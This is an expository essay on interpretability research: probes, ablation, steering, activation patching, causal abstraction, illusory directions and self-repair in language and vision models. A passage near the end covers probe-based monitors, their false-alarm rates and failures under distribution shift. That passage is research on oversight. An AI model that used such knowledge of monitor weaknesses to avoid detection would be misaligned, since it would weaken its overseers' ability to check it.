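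A natural next step after such a result is to remove more directions. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) recommends this and reports results for two models that process both images and text. In Chameleon-7B, intervening on a single direction had the expected effect on spatial reasoning. In BAGEL, the probe was also informative, but even removing sixteen directions did no damage specific to spatial reasoning. The paper concludes that the information was present in BAGEL but entangled with the model's general abilities.

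### Taking a direction apart

Tiwari and colleagues studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B and found that the components most closely aligned with it had little effect on the model's answers. The probe can therefore look like another direction that doesn't affect behaviour. The team obtained these components with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's states by adding up a few directions from a long list. Researchers use sparse autoencoders because a single direction from the list often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical form.

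Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18% of the answers. Removing the sixteen components most aligned with it changed only 6%. Tiwari and colleagues also chose sixteen components by both their alignment and how active they were, and removing those changed 17.6%. So the 6% result was low largely because the components had been ranked only by their angle to the probe.

Removing the sixteen most aligned components flipped fewer answers than removing the sixteen that mattered to both the probe and the output, even though it changed the state more (by 13.9% of its length, against 5.7%). A weak intervention therefore doesn't explain the smaller effect on answers. Redundancy is harder to rule out, since other components could have made up for the removed ones.

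The flips also cast doubt on whether the components affect the answer by representing whether a statement is true. In one test of 800 statements, removing the components shared by the probe and the output changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". This is partly because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but the removal also changed a larger share of the "True" answers (12%) than of the "False" ones (4%). Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The components seem to have made the model more likely to answer "True", whether or not that was correct.

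Sparse autoencoders can themselves cause null results. Tiwari and colleagues also tried the method on a probe for cheating in computer code, in the model Qwen3-8B. The rebuilt states kept only 26% of the signal the probe relied on. Removing fifty components changed a third of the probe's readings on the rebuilt states but only 2% on the original ones. Without this check, a researcher could have mistaken a poor reconstruction for evidence that a component had no effect.

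### Gains, losses and a weak push

People tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open, such as a fall in the price of shares they hold, than after one they have settled by selling. Economists call this the realization effect. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) asked whether Google's language model Gemma 3 4B distinguishes open from settled outcomes and whether the distinction affects its choices.

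Subtracting the model's average state at layer 18 on 756 prompts about open outcomes from its average on 756 matching prompts about settled ones gave a direction. In 91% of new pairs, the prompt about the settled outcome lay further along this direction. In the pairs that asked the model to choose a bet, the figure was 81%.

Walsh and Barkett then steered the model along this direction while it chose a bet between 1 and 1,000 francs and a level of risk from 1 to 5. They ran 648 prompts at each steering strength and compared each valid reply with the reply to the same prompt without steering. The median change was zero at every strength. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs when they steered towards "settled", but it also rose by 12 when they steered towards "open".

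Another test shows why this is not strong evidence that the direction has no effect on behaviour. Walsh and Barkett asked the model whether each outcome was open or settled. Without steering, it chose "settled" for 14% of the prompts, although half of them were about settled outcomes. Steering raised this to 20% or lowered it to 12%, depending on which way it pushed. If steering barely changed the model's answers about the property the direction encodes, we should not expect it to change the model's bets. This test was flawed, however, because some prompts contained the instructions twice.

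Walsh and Barkett argue that their steering was not too weak, because even weak steering in the opposite direction should have reversed the change. But steering too weak to matter would produce small changes of either sign by chance, which is roughly what they found. They also steered at only one layer and only at the last token, so the direction might have worked at other layers or tokens.

A comparison without steering is more convincing. Across matched prompts, the size of the difference between the model's two states had almost no correlation with the difference between its two bets (0.07) or its two levels of risk (0.00). This fits the view that the model registers whether an outcome is settled but does not use that information when it bets. Walsh and Barkett acknowledge that the direction could also track something broader, such as the difference between words for open and closed things.

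The strength of the push is also a concern in a larger study, Xun's *Lagged Coupling* (2026), which tested six sizes of the Pythia language models at eight stages of training. Probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 by the first stage, after 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. Steering along the probes' directions had no more effect than steering along random directions in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage. But the main measurements used a push of the same length throughout, while the typical size of the states along the probe's direction grew by up to 57 times, so the push became weaker relative to the states. Xun replies that stronger pushes did no better in the combinations that showed no effect. This partly answers the concern about strength, but the probes' directions may still have been poor ones for steering.

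### Copies and late corrections

Huang and Chang avoided both problems in their study of a vision transformer that counts shapes. They replaced whole states, so they did not need a probe to choose a direction, and they used replacements that the network had produced on other images.

Their network reads its final answer from a summary token. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from this token with about 90% accuracy. Yet replacing the token's state with one from an image with a different count changed the answer only when the replacement was made in the last layers. After earlier replacements, the later layers probably corrected the token's state by writing information from the image patches into it. The network may well have used what the token contained, even though these earlier replacements didn't change the answer.

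The patches show the opposite pattern, as replacing them affects the answer in the middle layers, while the count can be read from them in the last ones. Huang and Chang mostly replaced the state of one shape at a time, so the other patches could have preserved the count in the last layers too. Replacing two shapes at once, in an image that should have had four, also had no effect in the last three layers, but the background patches and the summary token still held the old count. Since replacing the summary token alone did change the answer in these layers, the patches probably held unused copies by then.

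In the middle layers, the problem is with the probe rather than the intervention. The probe was trained on only about 750 images, while the state has 768 numbers. With so little data, a linear probe can fit the training labels in many ways, most of which fail on new images. A probe trained on more images might have read some of the information that this one missed.

When Huang and Chang moved the state of a rectangle from an image with three shapes into an image with only the rectangle, the answer rose from 1 to 2 but never to 3. This confirms that the state influenced the count but contained only part of the information about it.

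A different kind of redundancy can hide an effect when researchers measure only accuracy. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied how Pythia models complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". One attention head, a part of a layer that collects information from other tokens, helps the model choose "Mary" by making "John" less likely. In the model with a billion parameters, replacing this head's output with its average substantially reduced the preference for the right name, but the model still chose that name 99% of the time. Networks can also compensate for damage while they run, which makes a null result even harder to interpret.

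### What a probe establishes

A successful probe shows that a network's internal state contains information that a method as simple as the probe can extract. This limits the possible explanations of how the network works. For example, finding the count in the summary token's middle layers rules out the possibility that the network only starts to count near the end.

If a state carries no information about a property, the network cannot be getting that information from it. But a probe's failure doesn't show that the information is absent, as the middle-layer patches illustrate. It is safer to conclude that the information is absent when several kinds of probe fail and there are plenty of examples.

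A state may only need to be readable to be useful for monitoring. Xun argues that if states become readable before steering along the same directions works, probes can serve as early-warning sensors in the meantime. Probes can also detect what a model fails to report. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), researchers disturbed the states of OLMo models at one sentence in a short list and asked the model which sentence it was. A probe could identify the sentence even when the model's answer was wrong.

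Xun's results show that a monitor may reveal less about a model's future behaviour than it seems to. After 1,000 training steps, the largest model's own answers were barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52, while the probe scored at least 0.99. The probe may have been picking up something in the prompt's wording that the model could not yet use. If so, a monitor based on it would give an operator information about the prompt but not about what the model was going to do.

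Even an accurate monitor can also give mostly false alarms when harmful outputs are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If one output in a thousand is harmful, then out of 100,000 outputs it will correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 999. Only about 9% of its alarms will be real, so an operator would need a second check before acting on them.

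A monitor also has to keep working when the inputs change. Sharma and colleagues trained probes on strings of up to 64 brackets and tested them on strings of at least 128. The network still closed over 99% of distant brackets correctly on the longer strings. But the correlation between the depth probe's predictions and the true depth was only 0.18, down from 0.67 on strings like those used in training, and its errors were larger than if it had always predicted the average depth. A probe for the top of the stack stayed 100% accurate, so a probe can remain reliable even when removing its direction barely affects the network's answers.

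## What happens when the state is changed

To find out what a network would have done if a state had been different, researchers have to overwrite that state. What they can conclude depends on the value they put in.

### Choosing the new value

The usual interventions on a direction all have the same form. If h is the state and v is a direction of length 1, the state's position along v is v·h, and the intervention replaces h with h + αv. The methods differ only in the number α. For the state (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the position is 2, and the results are:

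| Method | α | Example | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation to zero | −v·h | −2 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Ablation to the average m | m − v·h | −1, if m = 1 | (1.4, 0.2) |
| Interchange with another input's state h′ | v·h′ − v·h | 3, if v·h′ = 5 | (3.8, 3.4) |
| Steering | any number the researcher picks | 10 | (8, 9) |

Ablation tests whether the network needs whatever lies along the direction. An interchange, which many researchers call activation patching, is more informative because we can predict the particular new answer it should produce. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". We can then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace one component's activations with those from the Eiffel Tower sentence. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that component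 probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

Steering can push a state far outside its normal range. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses an experiment on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a direction that was most active when the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge, whether in English, another language or a picture. When they held its activity at ten times the normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by claiming to be the bridge.

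Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model actively uses this direction to generate its output. The effect fits what the direction seems to represent, which supports their conclusion. But values far above the usual range could change the output even if ordinary values don't. To learn what the direction does at ordinary levels, we need to swap in ordinary values.

### Comparing a network with a simpler program

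A single successful swap might be a coincidence. Causal abstraction is a more systematic test. The researcher writes a simple program that might describe what the network does, matches each variable in the program to a part of the network, and checks whether changing a variable affects the program's output in the same way that changing the matching part affects the network's.

For a program with one variable X, matched to a part u of the network, the test has four steps:

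1. Pick two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the program on the base, but give X the value it has on the source.
3. Run the network on the base, but give u the value it has on the source.
4. Record whether the two outputs agree.

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which they agree.

In the four-unit network, the obvious program sets X to a and outputs X, so it always predicts the source's value of a. If we match X to h1, the network also outputs the source's value of a, and the score is 100%. If we match X to h2, h3 or g, the network still outputs the base's value of a, which equals the source's value half the time, so the score is 50%. Unit g scores no higher than the idle copy, although ablating g ruins every answer. Because an intervention with no effect can still score 50%, a score is informative only when compared with the score such an intervention would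 get.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two standards for such a program. The program is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. Interchange interventions are meant to test the second, harder standard.

Trained networks rarely store a variable in a single unit. Atticus Geiger and colleagues therefore proposed distributed alignment search, which rotates a layer's coordinates. Training adjusts only the rotation, not the network, so that swapping certain rotated coordinates between inputs produces the outputs that the program predicts. The researchers then measure how often these predictions hold on new pairs of inputs.

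### A game board inside a network

The best-known case of researchers changing a state according to what it seemed to represent involves Othello-GPT, the network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li and colleagues introduced the network in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They chose Othello because it has far too many possible games to memorise. The main training data consisted of games played with random legal moves, so the network learned which moves were legal but not which were good.

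Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes did poorly, but probes with a hidden layer did well. They then adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched a board with one square changed, and ran the rest of the network.

In the opening position, White has discs on D4 and E5, Black has discs on E4 and D5, and Black can play C4, D3, E6 or F5. If the disc on D4 were black, Black could play only E6, F5 or F6. So if a network relies on its record of D4, changing that record from white to black should make it stop predicting C4 and D3 and start predicting F6. This is a demanding test because merely damaging the network would be unlikely to produce exactly this change. Li and colleagues found that the network's predictions generally fitted the altered boards.

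In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes work well if we ask whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black. This largely answered the objection that a probe with a hidden layer may compute part of the answer itself, and that adjusting hundreds of activations to change its output might alter more than the network's representation of one square.

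Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players, and it represents each disc as belonging either to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is Black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the opponent is Black. Recovering its colour therefore requires checking whether two facts match, which a linear probe cannot do. A linear probe can recover who owns the disc, so Nanda and colleagues could change a square by adding a direction to the activations. This is a much simpler edit, which makes it less likely that the editing method itself produced the result.

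Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the probing to seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2. Using a method that needs no labelled examples, they matched the models' features to the board with up to 99% accuracy and found that the models had learned similar features. They call this considerably stronger evidence that such models learn the board. It supports the claim that the models contain information about the board, but only edits like those of Li and Nanda show that a model uses it.

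### New tasks on the same board

Someone who knows the position on an Othello board can answer many questions about it, such as which colour has more discs. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks trained on Othello moves could do something similar.

Vafa and colleagues gave every possible Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a network on a small sample of games with these labels. They then examined its predictions for other games, and repeated the procedure with new labels. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that relies on the board should give those sequences the same label. It should also tend to give different boards different labels over many repetitions. They scored the two tendencies separately, with 1 for a perfect network and 0 for an uninformative one. For comparison, they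 ran the procedure on networks that had not been trained on Othello.

| Network | Same board treated alike: untrained | Trained on Othello | Different boards told apart: untrained | Trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

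Training on Othello made every network except the transformer, the kind Li and colleagues used, better at treating the same board alike. It made all five networks worse at telling different boards apart.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the trained networks grouped together boards that allow the same next moves. They found that all the networks were more likely to confuse two boards if both had the same legal moves. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. They conclude that the networks recover "enough of" the board to calculate the next move.

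This is compatible with the earlier edits, because Li and colleagues judged an edit only by whether the predicted moves fitted the altered board. Their test could not show whether the network also uses squares that do not affect which moves are legal.

Vafa and colleagues' test also has limits, because fine-tuning changes the network's parameters, and random labels may be easier to learn from the last few moves than from the board, even for a network with a good record of the board. However, networks that did better on the test were also better at learning useful facts about the board, such as which colour had more discs, so the test seems to measure something that matters for other tasks.

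The same researchers found a more striking gap in a transformer trained on simulated orbits. It predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly, explaining over 99.99% of the variation. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. For each of five samples of solar systems, they got a different and nonsensical law of gravity. The network may still have had an internal state that was useful for predicting orbits, but any such state did not carry over to forces.

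### A direction that works by accident

Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping along a direction can change the output exactly as predicted even though the network does not normally use that direction. We can reproduce the effect by adding a unit d to the four-unit network and making the output the sign of g × h1 + 2d. The new unit is 0 on every ordinary input, so the network still outputs a without error.

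Now take the direction that mixes h3 and d equally. Suppose a is +1 on the base input and −1 on the source. The pair (h3, d) is (1, 0) on the base and (−1, 0) on the source, so the positions along the direction are 1/√2 and −1/√2, and α is −√2. The swap gives

(h3, d) = (1, 0) − √2 × (1/√2, 1/√2) = (0, −1).

The output becomes the sign of 1 − 2, which is −1, just as it would if we had swapped h1. Over all pairs of inputs, the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. But swapping h3 or d alone doesn't change the output, because no later step uses h3 and d is always 0. Swapping the mixed direction works because it uses information from h3 to set d, which affects the output, to −1, a value that no input produces.

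Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, on sentences like the earlier one in which John, whose name appears twice, gives Mary a drink. Wang and colleagues had already shown that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this record to output the other name. A block of 3,072 units in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads and contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction in this block, and another in the model's running list of activations after layer 8.

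Researchers swapped internal states between sentences that had the same two names in opposite order, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the right name. Without intervention, the model gives the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one. A reduction of 100% would make the two names equally likely on average, and a larger reduction would make the wrong name more likely.

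| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that no later step reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole block | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the running list | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name-choosing heads do not read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole running list | 123.6% | 54.8% |

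The direction in the block depends heavily on a part that cannot affect the output by itself, just as the mixed direction depends on h3. Swapping the whole block doesn't help either. The direction in the running list passes both checks.

Such accidents are probably common. GPT-2 compresses the block's 3,072 numbers into 768 before adding them to the running list, so at least three quarters of the block's dimensions have no effect on anything later and could hold idle copies like h3. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the block's weights with random ones, they still found a direction that changed the model's behaviour, and its effect was even stronger.

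The result also helps explain why researchers could edit a fact in a language model almost equally well in many places. Makelov and colleagues found that in the middle layers of the larger GPT-2 XL, a standard method of editing facts is nearly equivalent to intervening on one direction. The intervention lost almost all its effect when they removed the part of that direction that no later step reads. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the model stored the fact where researchers made the edit.

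Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by this definition. They also attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

Makelov and colleagues partly anticipate the first objection. In the example with d, we could describe the pair (h3, d) by p = (h3 + d)/√2 and q = (h3 − d)/√2 instead. The term 2d is then √2(p − q). On every ordinary input, p and q both equal a/√2, so each carries the answer. On this description, p has a real effect on the output, which q normally cancels. Makelov and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely to be common in trained networks, and point out that the random weights cannot have learned it.

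Williams and colleagues argue that there may be no single correct way to divide a network into parts, and that we should choose the division that best helps us predict, understand and control it. That seems right for p and q, since the arithmetic is the same either way. But a researcher who wants to know what produces answers on ordinary inputs has good reason to prefer interventions that keep the state close to values it normally takes. Under both descriptions, swapping the whole pair (h3, d) leaves the output unchanged.

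### When the map does the work

Distributed alignment search only rotates a layer's coordinates, so it assumes that each variable lies along one or more directions. But a network might store a variable in a more complicated way. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that almost any network matches almost any program if we allow any reversible map between the network's state and the program's variables.

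Suppose a researcher wrongly thinks the four-unit network first computes whether a and b agree, and then combines the result with b. She writes this as a program that sets X to a × b, which is +1 if they agree and −1 if they don't, and outputs X × b. This equals a, so her program always gives the same output as the network. But nothing in the network multiplies a by b, and h2, which holds b, has no effect on the output.

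If she matches X to a single unit, her program fails the interchange test. The best score is 82%, which is what a swap with no effect would get, because a × b is the same for two random inputs with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. But suppose she replaces the coordinates (h1, h2) with (h1 × h2, h2) and matches X to h1 × h2. For each pair of inputs, she replaces the base's h1 × h2 with the source's and converts back to the original units. This sets h1 to the source's a × b times the base's b, which is the output her program predicts. The score is now 100% because her map does the multiplication, which the network never does.

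The theorem of Sutter and colleagues requires five conditions:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can;
- different inputs always produce different states in every layer;
- in every layer, some state leads to each possible output;
- the network's layers can be matched to the order of steps in the program;
- the network performs the task correctly.

The second condition means that each state comes from only one input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute what the program would do with that input. The third means that the map can then find a state that makes the network give the matching output. The match therefore comes from information about the task and the network that is built into the map, and need not show how the network works.

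Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They trained a small neural network as the map for Pythia models on the task of choosing the right name. This map reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With the most complex map, the 410-million-parameter Pythia matched the program almost perfectly from the start of training, although the model itself did not begin to master the task until about step 3,000. Linear maps scored nearly perfectly only on the fully trained model.

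One reply is to allow only linear maps, which would rule out the multiplication in the example. This restriction also seems reasonable for language models, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. However, it notes that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols store them in a clearly non-linear way. If large models also store variables non-linearly, a linear map could miss them. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the maps were partly learning the task.

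Another reply is to test the map on cases unlike those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the learned map failed. Such a test exposes a map that has memorised its examples, but it would miss the map that multiplies h1 by h2, which works on every input. It also missed the direction in GPT-2's unused block, which Makelov and colleagues had already tested on new names, objects, places and sentence patterns. None of these precautions catches everything, so researchers need to restrict the map, test it on new cases and check for unnatural activations.

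### Removing a state without loss

A network may use a state even if removing that state makes no difference to its behaviour. Two states may both contribute to the behaviour from the start, so that either is enough. The case is harder when the second state takes over only after the first is removed.

Suppose the four-unit network outputs the sign of h1 unless h1 is 0, in which case it outputs the sign of h3. On ordinary inputs, h1 is never 0, so h1 alone determines every answer. If we ablate h1 by setting it to 0, h3 determines the answers instead, and the network still makes no mistakes. Philosophers discuss similar cases in which a second gunman would have fired if the first had missed. The first gunman caused the death even though the victim would have died anyway.

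Language models contain backups of this kind. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer while a model was recalling a fact, another attention layer increased its contribution to compensate. The paper raises the question of which layer is responsible for the answer, the one that normally produces it or the one that compensates. We should name the first to explain the original answer, but we need to know about both to predict what will happen if we try to remove the fact.

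We can estimate repair by comparing a component's direct contribution to the output with the total change when that contribution is removed. For example, if a head normally adds 2 points to the score of the next word, and replacing its output removes those 2 points but lowers the score by only 0.5, later components have made up 1.5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) applied this kind of measure to individual attention heads in Pythia-1B, over a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, and so did heads in models of other sizes and families. But the repair was incomplete, so removing a head often still affected the output.

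Self-repair can also occur after an interchange. It doesn't in the example with h1 and h3, where swapping h1 reverses the output because the backup responds only to a zero. But *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* replaced heads' outputs with values from other inputs and still found repair. To account for this, researchers can measure direct contributions as well as the final answer, and replace likely backups at the same time.

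The accidental direction in GPT-2 and the backup in Pythia both involve a route to the output that is inactive on ordinary inputs and becomes active when a researcher intervenes. In GPT-2, this route made an unused direction seem important, while a backup hides the importance of a state the model uses.

### Several mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz add that a model may use several kinds of mechanism in parallel even when it is undamaged. A model can learn a general rule and still keep simpler habits, such as completing a familiar phrase or relying on a cue that usually goes with the right answer. They argue that we should therefore ask which mechanisms perform a particular task rather than whether language models as a class understand or merely imitate.

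An average score is hard to interpret when a model uses parallel mechanisms. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, using a general rule on 60% of them and stored answers on the rest. If we swap the state that carries the rule's result, the output will match the prediction on all the rule-based questions and, by chance, on half of the others. The interchange intervention accuracy will be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. We would get the same score if the model always used the rule but our intervention worked only 60% of the time. To distinguish these cases, we have to check whether the failures fall on particular kinds of question.

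Othello-GPT may be an example. Vafa and colleagues cite work that found a collection of rules of thumb, rather than a single coherent procedure, inside a model trained on Othello. Such rules could still produce a record of the board that later layers use. The board edits would then succeed even though the record was less reliable in unusual games, and their success would not show how the network built the record.

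### How much use the experiments show

The direction in GPT-2's running list comes closest to meeting Harding's condition that a system must use the information a state carries. It separates sentences in which the repeated name comes first from those in which it comes second. Swapping it moves the model towards the answer that would be right for the other order, including on sentences with new names and wording. Most of this effect remains when Makelov and colleagues remove the part of the direction that the name-choosing heads do not read.

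They also traced how the information enters and leaves the direction. The heads that Wang and colleagues had identified in layers 7 and 8 write to it. The name-choosing heads are most sensitive to a direction only about 39° from this one, whereas two random directions in the running list would be almost at right angles. This is better evidence than a high interchange score alone, because it follows the information from the components that write it to those that read it.

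Even so, swapping the direction changed only 74.8% of the answers. Swapping the whole running list, which includes the direction, changed 54.8%, so some of the extra effect may come from training the direction to change the answer. Makelov and colleagues could check the direction so thoroughly only because others had already worked out by hand how GPT-2 does this task.

The Othello experiments show that the network uses a richer state, a board whose squares together determine many possible moves. The edits by Li and by Nanda are strong evidence that the network uses enough of the board to predict which moves are legal. They do not show that it uses every square a probe can read, and Vafa and colleagues' results make it doubtful that similar networks would rely on the whole board when learning something new.

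## When the internal state is right and the output is wrong

GPT-2 uses its record of which name came first to choose the right name. But the claim that an internal state guides a network is harder to support when the state contains the right answer and the network gives a wrong one. Researchers call this mismatch a knowledge-action gap or knowing-doing gap, and several groups tried to measure it in language models in 2026.

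### Missed emergencies

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave two language models 400 messages and notes about patients and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action. Doctors had judged 256 of them harmless and 144 hazardous, for example because of an overdose or a dangerous combination of drugs. One model, Qwen 2.5 7B, caught 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%). Yet a linear probe on its states at layer 23 had an AUROC of 0.982, meaning it would rank a random hazardous message above a random harmless one about 98.2% of the time.

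Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between the AUROC and the detection rate, but the two measure different things. The detection rate depends on how readily the model raises an alarm, while the AUROC does not depend on where we set the alarm threshold. A model that called every message an emergency would have a detection rate of 100%. The detection rate also leaves out the 40 harmless messages that Qwen flagged.

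Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96.25% of the messages correctly, while Qwen's own answers were right for 281 messages, or 70%, a gap of 26 points. The probe made 15 mistakes. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, it would still have caught 129 of the 144 hazards, or 90%.

Part of that gap comes from the scoring. A program searched Qwen's replies for phrases such as "call 911" and "call your doctor", and counted a hazard as missed if it found none. The prompt gave "contact doctor" as an example recommendation, but the list did not include it. When scored with a better list, Qwen caught 72.9% of the hazards and missed 39.

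The probe may also have had an easy task. A doctor wrote half of the messages for the study, and 66% of those were hazardous. The other half were real messages, of which only 6% were hazardous. A probe that detected only which half a message came from would be right 80% of the time and have an AUROC of 0.83. The actual probe did better, but its AUROC was already 0.96 at the first layer. The researchers averaged the states over all the tokens in a message, so the first-layer averages probably reflect little more than which words the message contains. The researchers do not report the probe's results for the two halves separately.

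### Attempts to correct the answers

Basu and colleagues tried four ways of turning missed hazards into caught ones. The table includes two comparisons with random changes.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, hazard components raised at layer 14 | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
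| Qwen, steering at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Steerling-8B, the second model, has a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts, and a researcher can set each one to any value between 0 and 1. Basu and colleagues tried five fixed values for the twenty concepts most closely associated with each hazard, and oddly, setting them to zero worked best. Changing random concepts had a similar effect, so the intervention seems only to have disturbed the model. The concepts carried little signal, since 99.92% of their values were below 0.01. The study reports no probe for Steerling-8B, so we do not know whether that model had a knowledge-action gap.

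For the second method, Basu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on Qwen's states and found 3,695 components associated with hazards. Raising the top twenty to their average level in caught cases, or to twice that level, changed no results. Raising random components changed nothing either. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated, but the autoencoder's reconstruction errors alone should have changed at least a few answers, so the edit may not have taken effect properly.

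The other two methods steered Qwen from its average state on missed hazards towards its average state on caught ones. At strength 1, this did as much harm as good. At strength 10, it corrected 19 missed hazards and lost 4 that Qwen had caught. The direction probably helped, because a random direction at strength 5 corrected 3 and lost 9. The study reports these results only for hazards, so the steering may simply have made Qwen recommend urgent care more often, including for harmless messages.

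Basu and colleagues conclude that current methods correct a minority of errors at best. That is fair for the methods they tried, but none of those methods changed the state along the direction that the successful probe reads. The steering direction at layer 23 was about 60° away from the one that separates hazardous from harmless messages. The study therefore does not show whether Qwen uses the hazard information that the probe found.

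### Needing a tool and calling it

A model that has a calculator must decide when to use it. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked each model every question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary for that model if it got any of the ten answers wrong. Then they made a tool available and recorded whether the model called it.

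On 4,000 arithmetic problems, four models wrongly decided whether to use a calculator between 26.5% and 54% of the time. Qwen3-8B called the calculator 1,526 times when it did not need to and failed to call it 140 times when it did. Llama-3.1-8B more often made the opposite mistake, missing 1,204 necessary calls and making 335 unnecessary ones.

The researchers trained one probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. Both worked fairly well on arithmetic, though the probe for need was weaker on factual questions. The directions the two probes learned partly lined up in some middle layers, but they were nearly at right angles in the late layers at the last token, where the model is about to produce its first word. The same happened in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, where the cosine between the directions in the final layer was −0.02 for arithmetic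 and 0.03 for factual questions (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle).

Cheng and colleagues take the right angle between the two probe directions to explain why a model can represent the need for a calculator without calling it. But the angle may only reflect the weak correlation between needing the calculator and calling it, which, calculated from their counts, was 0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.22 for Qwen3-8B. Probes trained to predict weakly correlated things tend to learn different directions, regardless of how the network works. A right angle also doesn't rule out influence, because a layer can read from one direction and write its result along another.

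They also traced each mistake to one of two stages. If the probe identified the need correctly but the model's choice did not fit it, they attributed the mistake to the second stage, the step from recognition to action. Most mistakes were of this kind, including many where the probe's confidence was close to 100%. But the method is biased towards this result. With a perfect probe, it would assign every mistake to the second stage, even if the probe read the need from a copy that the model doesn't use, like h3.

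Steering along the direction for calling a tool reversed 94.5% to 100% of the wrong choices on arithmetic in the two models tested, so that direction does affect behaviour. The researchers did not steer along the direction for need, arguing that this would not be meaningful because no output faithfully shows whether a model has recognised a need. But the relevant output is the tool call, and if the state for need guides calling, changing that state should change the calls.

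They used the probe for need to override the model, forcing a call when the probe indicated a need and blocking one otherwise. On new arithmetic problems, this cut Qwen3-8B's wrong choices from 41.6% to 9.4%. The information was therefore good enough to act on, but the researchers' program acted on it rather than the model, as with the alarm connected to h3. As Cheng and colleagues point out, an arithmetic problem's surface features also reflect its difficulty, so the probe may have relied on something as simple as length.

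The model's stated judgement had more influence. When the researchers first asked Qwen3-8B whether a tool was necessary, its later choice contradicted its answer on only 2% of the arithmetic problems. But its answers were poor predictors of whether it needed a tool.

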